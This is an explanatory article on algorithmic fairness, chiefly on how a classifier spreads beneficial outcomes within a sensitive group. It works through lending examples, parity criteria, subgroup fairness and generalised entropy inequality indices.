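# Fairness within a sensitive group: how beneficial outcomes are spread among its members

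## How group fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study, across computer science, law and philosophy, of whether automated systems treat people fairly when they decide, for example, who gets a loan, a job interview or release on bail. Each decision has a beneficial outcome, the one the person wants. A sensitive group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex or race, that the decision should not depend on. Researchers usually judge a system by comparing how often different sensitive groups get the beneficial outcome.

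Fairness within a sensitive group concerns how a system spreads beneficial outcomes among the group's members, for instance among women rather than between women and men. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) points out that the field's measures compare groups and largely ignore how outcomes are spread within them. The measures all start from a classifier, and the way they work explains this gap.

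### A classifier and its four possible results

A binary classifier is a rule that takes what a lender knows about an applicant, such as income and credit history, and returns one of two answers, accept or refuse. Most classifiers first compute a score, which is higher for applicants who look more likely to repay. The lender then sets a threshold and accepts everyone who scores above it.

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If the score is an accurate probability of repayment and both mistakes cost the same, a threshold of 1/2 makes the fewest errors. In lending, a default usually loses far more than a repaid loan earns, so the best threshold is higher. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) assume a ratio of six to one for illustration. At that ratio, a lender breaks even on an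 applicant whose probability of repaying is 6/7, or about 0.86.

The other ingredient is the true label, which is whether the applicant would repay. The lender doesn't know this when deciding, and may never learn it about the people it refuses. Suppose, though, that 20 women and 20 men apply to the same lender, and the labels of all 40 are known.

| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted (true positive) | 8 | 12 |
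| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 2 | 3 |
| Would default, accepted (false positive) | 2 | 1 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 8 | 4 |

"Positive" here means repayment and acceptance, so a false negative is an applicant who would have repaid but is refused a loan. Models of loan default often treat default as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion, so it helps to check which convention each work uses.

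### Group rates and the criteria built on them

Four rates summarise the table, and each divides one count by another.

| Rate | Share of whom? | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted, among all applicants | 10/20 = 50% | 13/20 = 65% |
| True positive rate | Accepted, among those who would repay | 8/10 = 80% | 12/15 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Accepted, among those who would default | 2/10 = 20% | 1/5 = 20% |
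| Positive predictive value | Would repay, among those accepted | 8/10 = 80% | 12/13 = 92% |

A parity criterion takes one or more of these rates and requires them to be equal across groups. Write $\hat{Y} = 1$ for acceptance, $Y = 1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $A$ for the group. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is equality of acceptance rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{women}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{men}).$$

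The lender in the example fails it, and also fails a looser version, the 80% rule, which requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least four fifths of the higher one. Here the ratio is 50/65, or about 0.77.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that take the true label into account. Equal opportunity is equality of true positive rates:

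$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{women}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{men}).$$

Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would default, so false positive rates must also match. The lender meets both criteria but fails again on predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values across groups. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), these four criteria remain the most widely used measures of group fairness.

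So the same 40 decisions are fair by two common criteria and unfair by two others. The reason is that 75% of the men would repay and only 50% of the women. If $p$ is the share of a group that would repay, its positive predictive value is

$$\frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Hold those two equal across groups, let $p$ differ, and the predictive values must come apart unless one of the two rates is zero.

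Researchers have long disagreed about which criterion to prefer. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier, which in the example would accept ten women and fifteen men. They also object that it is easy to satisfy with bad decisions, since the lender could close its gap by accepting three more women who will all default. Equalised odds avoids the first problem because a perfect classifier always satisfies it. Its critics point out that when groups repay at different rates, the most accurate classifier generally has unequal error rates, so forcing them to be equal means predicting less accurately for some group than the lender could. They add that the label may itself be a product of past injustice, in which case equal error rates are worth little.

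Real credit data show how much the choice matters. Barocas and colleagues used Federal Reserve figures from 2003 on the credit scores and later payment records of 174,047 people. They set score thresholds to maximise a lender's profit under different constraints. With no fairness constraint, creditworthy Asian borrowers passed the threshold at twice the rate of creditworthy Black borrowers. When acceptance rates had to be equal, the false positive rate was more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group.

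Another criterion, calibration within groups, applies to the score rather than the decision. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about eighty of every hundred applicants with a score of 0.8 repay. The criterion requires this among women and among men separately, so that a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups.

The field became prominent through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that gives defendants in US courts a score for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news site ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often whatever their race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts how computer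 scientists soon proved that a score can meet both standards only in highly unusual circumstances. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the score would have to predict perfectly.

### Equal impact and equal treatment

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues call this family of measures "equality of impact". A classifier has equal impact if the rate of beneficial outcomes is the same in every sensitive group. That rate can be the acceptance rate, the true positive rate or the positive predictive value, so the term is precise only once a rate has been chosen.

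Equal treatment requires that the rule for making decisions not depend on a person's sensitive trait, whatever results the rule produces. A lender that deletes the column for sex from its data to meet this condition may change little, because other columns carry the same information. Many features that each correlate slightly with sex, such as the websites in a browsing history, can together predict it accurately, and a model trained on them can make nearly the same decisions as before.

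Equal treatment and equal impact can also conflict. Hardt and colleagues' method for reaching equalised odds gives each group its own threshold on an existing score, so two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because one is a man and the other a woman.

A separate line of work, from control theory, uses "equal impact" for something else. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, consider people who deal with the same system again and again. Equal treatment then concerns a single round. Equal impact holds if each individual's average result over the long run settles at the same value, wherever that individual started:

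$$\frac{r_{i,1} + r_{i,2} + \dots + r_{i,n}}{n} \longrightarrow m \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows, with the same } m \text{ for every person } i,$$

where $r_{i,n}$ is person $i$'s result in round $n$. Their example is a lender that offers $50,000 to anyone who has never defaulted. The rule is uniform, but a poorer group will default more often on a loan of that size and will end up shut out of credit. A limit of three times salary would treat people less equally in their sense, though it could let the same group repay and build a credit history. (Under the definition of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues a salary-based limit is still equal treatment, since it makes no use of the sensitive trait.) The long-run usage is still current: Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.interconnect*, built a software toolkit around it. It is a standard for individuals over time, whereas equality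 of a group rate can be checked on a single round of decisions.

### Chances, and fairness between individuals

In this section, a person's chance is the probability, before the decision is made, that they will get the beneficial outcome. This differs from the score, which in lending estimates whether an applicant will repay. If the lender approves applicants who score above 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.51 has a chance of 1 of getting the loan, and an applicant who scores 0.49 has a chance of 0.

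A deterministic classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so each person's chance of being accepted is either 0 or 1. Most models in use are deterministic (Binns, 2020, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*). A randomised classifier leaves part of the decision to chance. The crudest version either accepts everyone, with probability 0.3, or accepts no one, so every applicant has a 0.3 chance of being accepted.

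A more useful version is the random ensemble, a set of ordinary classifiers from which the lender draws one at random for each decision. If the lender draws classifier $j$ with probability $p(j)$, an applicant's chance of acceptance is the sum of $p(j)$ over the classifiers that would accept that applicant. For example, if three classifiers have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an applicant whom only the first and third would accept has a 3/4 chance.

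A lender may need to randomise some decisions to satisfy equalised odds. If the score predicts repayment better for men than for women, the lender can match the error rates only by giving up some accuracy on the men, for example by using a partly random threshold for them.

It is also built into the best-known definition of fairness between individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from cases in which statistical parity holds and yet the outcome for an individual is "blatantly unfair". Their alternative is that similar people should get similar outcomes. It presupposes a metric, a function $d(x,y)$ that measures how far apart two people are for the task at hand. A classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and for every pair of people it must satisfy

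$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ is a distance between distributions. With two possible outcomes and the simplest choice of $D$, the left side is just the difference between the two people's chances. Applicants at distance 0.1 may have chances of 0.70 and 0.62, but not 0.70 and 0.50. A deterministic classifier can hardly ever comply, because wherever it draws its line, two people on either side of it differ by a full 1.

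Dwork and colleagues say that one of the most challenging aspects of their framework is justifying the assumption that a similarity metric is available. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply one. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason individual fairness has been less common than group fairness in applied work.

Individual fairness rules out some arbitrary distinctions within a group, but it is a condition on pairs of people and does not measure how evenly outcomes are spread among the group's members. Giving all 20 women a 0.5 chance of a loan satisfies it under any metric. A set of chances that climbs in small steps from 0.05 to 0.95 could also satisfy it, provided the metric puts the women at the two ends far enough apart.

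### Every group rate is an average

The group measures have a different limitation, and it follows from their form. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, write many of them as one equation. Pick a function $c$ of a person's features, take its average in each group, and require

$$\mathbb{E}[c(X) \mid \text{group } a] - \mathbb{E}[c(X) \mid \text{group } b] = 0.$$

For demographic parity, $c$ is 1 for an accepted person and 0 for a refused one. For equalised odds, the average is taken first over those who would repay and then over those who would default. Predictive parity compares a ratio of two averages. A theorem shows that if the two groups differ at all in their features, no finite list of such criteria can certify fairness, because some other criterion of the same kind will always fail.

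Adding more group fairness criteria would not help with fairness within a group. If the two groups had identical features, any algorithm that ignored group membership would satisfy every criterion, even if it allocated loans by an irrelevant feature such as shoe size.

An equal rate therefore gives an individual only a limited guarantee. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) write in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that statistical definitions give guarantees to "average" members of protected groups. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, trace this limit to the word "rate" itself. In their example, a society is split evenly between men and women and between blue and green people. A classifier that jails every blue man and every green woman, and nobody else, has the same false positive rate for men as for women and for blue people as for green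 people.

The same holds for the lender's 20 women. Their acceptance rate of 50% is the average of their individual chances of acceptance, which are 1 for ten women and 0 for the other ten. The average would still be 50% if another classifier accepted the other ten instead, or if a lottery gave all 20 a chance of one half.

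## Equal rates between groups and equal chances within one

Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so a defendant's result depends partly on which judge they get. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked what happens to this variety when one algorithm replaces all the judges, and whether a random ensemble could restore some of it. In one of their examples, three classifiers have the same acceptance rates for men and women and differ only in how they spread acceptances among the women.

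### Four men, four women and three classifiers

The original example places people on a plane with two features, but eight loan applicants, four men and four women, are enough to reproduce it. The features here are income and length of credit history. Two of the men have a high income and a long history, and the other two have neither. Women 1 and 2 have a high income and a short history, and women 3 and 4 have a low income and a long history. Classifier $C_1$ accepts everyone with a high income, and $C_2$ accepts everyone with a long history. The ensemble tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between $C_1$ and $C_2$. The table also lists a true label for each applicant, which the original example doesn't need.

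| Applicant | High income | Long history | Would repay | Chance under $C_1$ | Chance under $C_2$ | Chance under the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 2 | yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 3 | no | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man 4 | no | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 1 | yes | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Woman 3 | no | yes | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
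| Woman 4 | no | yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three classifiers accept 50% of men and 50% of women. $C_1$ and $C_2$ agree about every man, so two men are certain to get a loan and two are certain not to, however the coin lands. The two classifiers disagree about every woman, so the ensemble gives each woman a 50% chance of a loan.

The ensemble's 50% for women is an expected rate. With a separate toss for each applicant, anywhere from none to all four of the women may get a loan, and exactly two do in only 6 of the 16 equally likely cases. A single toss for the whole batch would always give loans to exactly two women, but each woman's chance is one half either way.

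The intra-group distribution is the list of the members' chances. For the women it is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ under $C_1$, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ under $C_2$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ under the ensemble. For the men it is always $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. If $q_i$ is the chance of member $i$ in a group of $n$ people, the group's acceptance rate is the mean of its list:

$$\bar{q} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}{n}.$$

When the chosen rate is acceptance, equal impact requires only that the women's list and the men's list have the same mean. When it is the true positive rate, the requirement is the same, but the means cover only the members who would repay.

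Moving from $C_1$ to $C_2$ changes which women get a loan but not the spread, since both lists hold two ones and two zeros. Moving from either of them to the ensemble changes the spread, because $C_1$ and $C_2$ each determine in advance which women will get a loan, while the ensemble gives all the women the same chance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues were interested in this change of spread.

### Why the group rates stay the same

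More generally, exchanging the chances of any two members of the same group who have the same true label changes none of the group's rates.

To see why, let $S_1$ be the sum of the chances of the members who would repay, and $S_0$ the sum for the members who would default. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of people in these two sets. Then the four standard rates are

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{S_1 + S_0}{n_1 + n_0}, \qquad \text{true positive rate} = \frac{S_1}{n_1},$$

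$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{S_0}{n_0}, \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{S_1}{S_1 + S_0}.$$

The exchange swaps two terms in one of the sums, which doesn't change its total. The counts don't change either, so all four rates stay the same, and so does any fairness measure that compares them between groups.

In the table, $C_1$ becomes $C_2$ if women 1 and 3, who would both repay, swap chances, and women 2 and 4, who would both default, do the same. Averaging the chances within each pair instead gives every woman one half, which is the ensemble, and also leaves $S_1$ and $S_0$ unchanged. In general, a lender can redistribute chances freely among people of the same group and label, as long as the total stays fixed.

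The lender with 20 female applicants accepted eight of the ten who would repay and two of the ten who would default. There are 45 ways to choose the eight and 45 ways to choose the two, so the lender could have accepted any of 2,025 different sets of women and had the same four rates.

The condition that the labels match matters. Suppose that under $C_1$ woman 1, who would repay, exchanged chances with woman 4, who would default. The women's acceptance rate would still be 50%, but their true positive rate would fall from one half to zero. So criteria based on error rates partly constrain the distribution within a group, because they fix the total chance of acceptance among people who would repay, though not each person's share.

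Tests of this kind are oblivious, a term Hardt and colleagues use for any property of a classifier that depends only on the joint distribution of the true label, the group and the decision. With two labels, two groups and two decisions, that distribution consists of eight probabilities. In the example with eight applicants, each is 1/8 under $C_1$, $C_2$ and the ensemble, so no oblivious test of the decisions can distinguish the three.

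They accepted this kind of limit deliberately, because outsiders often can't see a model's workings or its training data, and going beyond the joint distribution requires subjective judgements or causal assumptions about particular features.

Detecting an uneven spread takes less than that, however. The definition of an oblivious property also covers scores, which replace the decision in the joint distribution. If each person's score is her chance of getting a loan, the joint distribution includes the list of the women's chances, without names. That is enough to distinguish the ensemble from $C_1$, though not $C_1$ from $C_2$. In practice the chances are hard to obtain, because one round of decisions shows only whether each woman got a loan, not how likely she was to get one. An auditor would have to inspect the decision rule or run it many times on the same people.

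### What the 2017 paper asked for

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wrote that they knew of no measure of algorithmic fairness that captured whether beneficial outcomes are spread evenly across all members of a group. They named this property intra-group fairness, as opposed to inter-group fairness, and called for "new notions of distributional fairness".

The paper proposes no formula for how evenly a classifier spreads its outcomes, and no rule for weighing evenness against accuracy. On the ethics, it states only that "one could make the case" that the ensemble is fairer. Whether the ensemble is fairer depends on whether people with equal claims should have equal chances.

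The paper also leaves open whose chances should be equal. Its introduction refers to spreading outcomes more uniformly among deserving users, but its example concerns all women. Suppose a lender could identify women 1 and 3 as the ones who would repay, and gave each of them a one-half chance of a loan and women 2 and 4 no chance. Chances would then be equal among the deserving women but not among all the women.

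The claim to novelty needs some qualification, because Dwork and colleagues had noticed much the same problem in 2011. They describe cases in which a minority's overall rate is acceptable but the choice of members is not. In one, an organisation looking for talent picks the wrong members of a minority because it doesn't know that this minority steers its best students towards different subjects. In another, a firm deliberately selects unqualified minority candidates to build a case against hiring more of them. An advertiser can also satisfy statistical parity for a minority as a whole and still single out parts of it.

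Their own condition, that similar people get similar chances, can also separate the three classifiers. If a regulator set the distance between any two women to zero for lending, every woman would need the same chance. The ensemble would meet the condition for women, but $C_1$ and $C_2$ would not. If the regulator did the same for men, the ensemble would fail too, since two of the men always get the beneficial outcome and two never do. If the metric allowed different chances for people with different incomes, $C_1$ might be acceptable.

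So a test that could detect the difference did exist in 2017, for anyone with a similarity metric. What was missing was a measure of degree for a whole group, one that shows how unevenly a classifier spreads its outcomes. (Inequality indices from economics can do this.)

### Splitting the groups more finely

An obvious fix is to compare smaller groups, which needs no new kind of measure. Under $C_1$, the acceptance rate is 100% for women with a high income and zero for women with a low income. Under the ensemble, both rates are 50%. Anyone who thought to compare these two groups of women would see the difference.

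Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, developed this idea for combinations of sensitive traits. In their example, race and sex each independently divide the population in half, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women. This is the same pattern as in the earlier example of blue and green people, with acceptance in place of jail.

| Acceptance rate | Black | White | Both races |
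|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by sex and by race each find equal rates. Yet no black woman and no white man ever gets the beneficial outcome, which is visible only in the four inner cells. If the true labels are independent of both traits, the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity for each trait taken alone. The authors call this fairness gerrymandering, after drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and stress that it can arise unintentionally.

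This pattern occurs in real systems. *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) describes Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face recognition systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The error rates were at most 0.3% for white men, 1.7% to 7.1% for white women, 0.7% to 12.0% for Black men, and 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women. An audit by sex alone would have averaged the rates for Black women with the much lower rates for white women.

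The remedy that Kearns and colleagues propose is subgroup fairness. An auditor chooses a large family of subgroups, for instance every combination of the protected traits, and checks each one. For a subgroup $g$, let $\alpha(g)$ be its share of the population and $\beta(g)$ the absolute difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The classifier passes if

$$\alpha(g) \cdot \beta(g) \le \gamma \quad \text{for every subgroup } g \text{ in the family,}$$

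where $\gamma$ is a tolerance that the auditor sets. In the example, black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 0.5 below the overall rate, so the product is 0.125. Women as a whole have a product of zero. The same definition works for false positive rates, with both quantities restricted to people whose true label is negative. A parallel proposal, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), asks for calibrated scores in every one of a large collection of subgroups, and proves that a predictor can achieve this without being much more complex than the description of the subgroups.

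Checking so many subgroups is computationally hard. An auditor who can use or leave out each of $d$ traits has $2^d$ combinations to check, which is more than a million for 20 traits. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is essentially the same task as learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected traits alone. If race and sex together predict who gets accepted, for example, then the people predicted to be accepted form a subgroup whose acceptance rate differs from the overall rate. Auditing is therefore intractable in the worst case, even for simple families of subgroups, but auditors can use ordinary machine learning methods, which often do well on problems that are hard in theory.

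Their training method is a game between two programs. An auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a learner adjusts the classifier to reduce it while keeping errors low. The two programs repeat this for thousands of rounds.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether equal rates on each single trait are usually enough on real data. They used four datasets, covering crime in US communities, bar exam results, students' grades and income, and equalised false positive rates either across single traits or across all subgroups that a linear rule over the protected traits could define. The single-trait method did much worse on subgroup fairness on every dataset except the bar exam data, where subgroup fairness took almost nothing extra to achieve.

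The loss of accuracy varied by dataset. On the crime data, reducing the largest violation from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, this reduction shrinks a gap in the false positive rate from 26 percentage points to less than 5. On the student data, the subgroup method removed the violation and increased error by 2%.

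These results are decent evidence that gerrymandering happens in practice without anyone arranging it. They are weaker evidence that the remedy works on new data, because they all come from the training data. The smallest dataset had only 396 people, and a classifier can satisfy many constraints on so few people without satisfying them on others.

### Groups too small to measure

Splitting a population quickly produces groups with very few members. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated when a group is too small for an audit of acceptance rates. Suppose a lender's applicants include a subgroup of ten people. If the lender refuses 30% of all applicants, it must refuse at least six of the ten before the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. The number is eight if it refuses 40% overall, and nine if it refuses 50%. If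 it refuses 90%, no group of fewer than 35 people can provide significant evidence of disadvantage, even if the lender refuses all of them.

Many common tests don't account for group size. The 80% rule, for example, applies the same threshold to a group of 10 as to a group of 10,000, so in small groups it will often flag differences that are due only to chance.

Subgroup fairness handles the problem through the factor $\alpha(g)$, which gives small groups little weight. The definition by Kearns and colleagues lets an auditor disregard a group that is a small enough fraction of the population, which they consider necessary for reliable estimates. But since $\beta(g)$ can't exceed 1, any subgroup whose share of the population is at most $\gamma$ passes automatically. With a tolerance of 0.01, a lender could refuse every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of its applicants and still pass.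 Ferrara and colleagues quote the same criticism from an earlier survey.

The alternative is to keep small groups at full weight and account for the uncertainty explicitly. Ferrara and colleagues' test uses a standard large-sample formula when there are at least 30 acceptances and 30 refusals both inside and outside the subgroup. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method that simulates the range of gaps compatible with the data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) extends the idea to training. Methods that penalise every observed gap can lose accuracy by correcting gaps that exist only in the sample. The paper's proposed penalty concentrates on gaps too large for chance to explain, and on sparse data it gives a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the existing methods tested alongside it.

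The accompanying fairness score measures how far the confidence interval for a gap lies from zero. The score is 5 points if the interval runs from 5 to 40 percentage points, and zero if it runs from −10 to 40. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a score of zero means only that the data don't prove a violation. For example, if a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, a group of 20 people scores zero even when the lender refuses every one of them.

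Other measures face the same shortage of data. According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), comparing the best-treated subgroup with the worst-treated one requires an estimate for every subgroup, and many standard distances between whole distributions need a sample that grows exponentially. A more recent distance, designed for intersectional fairness, needs far less data. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) notes the irony that requiring fairness for every combination of traits loses the statistical power that was a reason to use groups.

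*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats small groups as a moral problem as well as a statistical one. This seems right, because dividing people into finer groups is supposed to help those who face several disadvantages at once, and they are usually in the smallest groups.

### Traits that nobody listed

More data would solve the problem of small cells, but an audit of subgroups would still split people only by the traits on the auditor's list. In the model Kearns and colleagues use, the auditor doesn't see a person's other features and may not even know they exist. Their example is consumer data that a credit scoring company has bought.

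The exchange argument therefore applies again inside each cell. Two black women with the same true label can exchange their chances without changing any rate for women, for black people or for black women. Suppose the four women in the original example have the same race, age and religion. An audit over every combination of sex, race, age and religion puts them in one cell with a rate of 50%, so $C_1$ and the ensemble both pass.

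An auditor could add income to the list, which would expose $C_1$. But a lender presumably has a good reason to treat people with different incomes differently, and equal acceptance rates across income groups would rule that out. The auditor would have to decide which traits may affect a person's chance. Similarity metrics are so hard to supply because they require much the same judgement.

### One person per group

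Kong argues that if every list of traits leaves something out, the auditor faces a dilemma. The auditor must either keep dividing groups into smaller ones without end, or stop somewhere arbitrary and allow gerrymandering within the groups that remain. *Unfairness in AI* (2022), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), follows the first option to its conclusion, dividing Black women into those who are working-class, queer, disabled and so on, until only individuals are left.

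One reply is that the choice of groups need not be arbitrary. Kong herself thinks intersectionality is about structures of oppression, such as racism and sexism, and only secondarily about combinations of attributes. That could give an auditor a principled point at which to stop subdividing groups. It would not fix an uneven spread of outcomes within the final groups, which is the problem in the 2017 example.

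Kearns and colleagues also reject checking every possible subgroup, but for a different reason. If an auditor may define a subgroup after seeing the results, any classifier that makes mistakes counts as unfair to the people it misclassifies. They want large, structured subgroups that are defined independently of the results.

If each group had only one member, its acceptance rate would be that person's chance of being accepted. Equal rates across all such groups would mean the same chance for everyone, so a lender could only accept everybody, accept nobody or hold a lottery, and could not use credit histories. Equal true positive rates are a little less drastic, since they require the same chance only for everyone who would repay, but a lender can't check this in advance without knowing who would repay. Kearns and colleagues observe that an earlier definition of individual fairness, under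 which a less qualified person should never be favoured over a more qualified one, imposes a similar requirement and needs strong assumptions about how features relate to true labels.

Even with those assumptions, comparing one-person groups would be a poor way to measure how evenly a classifier treats a group's members. The natural summary is the largest gap between any two members' chances, which can be the same for very different distributions. Among 1,000 women, the gap is 1 if 500 are certain of a loan and 500 are certain to be refused. It is also 1 if 999 are certain of a loan and one is certain to be refused.

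## Measuring how unevenly benefits are spread

Economists measure a country's income inequality with indices, single numbers that take account of every person's income, not only the highest and lowest. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) applied these indices to the decisions of classifiers. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar, Gummadi and Weller, who had called for new measures the year before, were among the authors. The paper's index differs between the two cases in which the largest gap is the same. It is 0.5 when 500 of 1,000 women are certain to get a loan and 500 are certain to be refused, and about 0.0005 when only one woman is certain to be refused.

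### From decisions to benefits

An inequality index needs one number per person. For a decision, Speicher and colleagues use a benefit that compares what a person receives with what the person deserves. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be 1 if the lender accepts person $i$, and $y_i$ be 1 if that person would repay. Then

$$b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1.$$

A correct decision gives a benefit of 1. An applicant who would repay but gets no loan has a benefit of 0, and an applicant who gets a loan and would default has a benefit of 2. The formula adds 1 to keep benefits from going negative, because many inequality indices can't handle negative values. It also uses the true label as the measure of what someone deserves, so any injustice that shaped the label also affects the benefit.

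Other definitions of benefit correspond to familiar group fairness criteria. For example, if acceptance counts as 1 and refusal as 0, a group's mean benefit is its acceptance rate, so demographic parity holds when the means are equal across groups.

### The index and how it splits

The paper asks for an index that meets five conditions:

- Anonymity: only the list of benefits matters, not who receives which.
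- Population invariance: copying the whole population any number of times changes nothing.
- The transfer principle: moving some benefit from a person with more to a person with less lowers the index, as long as the two don't change places.
- Zero normalisation: the index is zero when everyone has the same benefit.
- Subgroup decomposability: for any division into groups, the index is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part.

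The Gini index, the best-known measure of income inequality, fails the last condition. The generalised entropy index meets all five, and doubling everyone's benefit leaves it unchanged. For $n$ people, let $x_i$ be person $i$'s benefit divided by the mean benefit. The index is

$$I_\alpha(b) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{x_1^\alpha + x_2^\alpha + \dots + x_n^\alpha}{n} - 1\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a parameter that the user picks. (Separate formulas with logarithms cover $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$.) The experiments in the paper all use $\alpha = 2$, which makes the index half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their mean.

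Suppose that group $g$ makes up a share $f_g$ of the population, that its members have benefits $b^g$, and that its mean benefit is $z_g$ times the overall mean. Then the index splits exactly:

$$I_\alpha(b) = \underbrace{\sum_g f_g\, z_g^\alpha\, I_\alpha(b^g)}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\Big(\sum_g f_g\, z_g^\alpha - 1\Big)}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if every member received their group's mean benefit. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, point out that many group fairness criteria implicitly assume that all members of a group fare alike. The within-group part measures how far members' actual benefits depart from that assumption.

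### Ten people and two classifiers

The paper's own example has two classifiers and ten people in three groups. We call the classifiers $D_1$ and $D_2$ here because the paper gives them the same labels as the 2017 pair.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | a | a | b | b | b | b | c | c | c | c |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
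| Decision of $D_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit under $D_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decision of $D_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit under $D_2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(The paper's illustration prints the benefits of $D_1$ the other way round, with 2 for a false negative. The totals come out the same, because the mean is 1 and groups b and c are equally large.)

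$D_1$ accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Its ten benefits have a mean of 1 and their squares add up to 14, so the index at $\alpha = 2$ is $(14 - 10)/20 = 0.2$. The within-group part is calculated as follows.

| Group | Mean benefit | Index inside the group | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| b | 1.25 | 0.220 | 0.625 | 0.1375 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.225 | 0.0375 |

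The contributions total 0.175, and the remaining 0.025 is inequality between the groups. Group b is better off on average because $D_1$ gives loans to two of its members who would default.

The weights add up to 1.05. Jin and colleagues note that they are guaranteed to add up to 1 only when $\alpha$ is 0 or 1. At $\alpha = 2$, a group's weight increases when its mean benefit rises, so the within-group part can change even if the inequality inside every group stays the same.

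$D_2$ has a total of 0.3 and a between-group part of zero, yet it fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and every other group criterion that the paper lists. Each group has as many false positives as false negatives, so they cancel out in the group's mean. A classifier can therefore fail the usual tests even when its between-group part is zero.

### When a smaller gap means a wider spread

Suppose the lender had to use either $D_1$ or $D_2$ and didn't care about accuracy. If it wanted the lowest total inequality, it would choose $D_1$. If it minimized only the between-group part, it would choose $D_2$, and inequality within groups would be 0.3 instead of 0.175.

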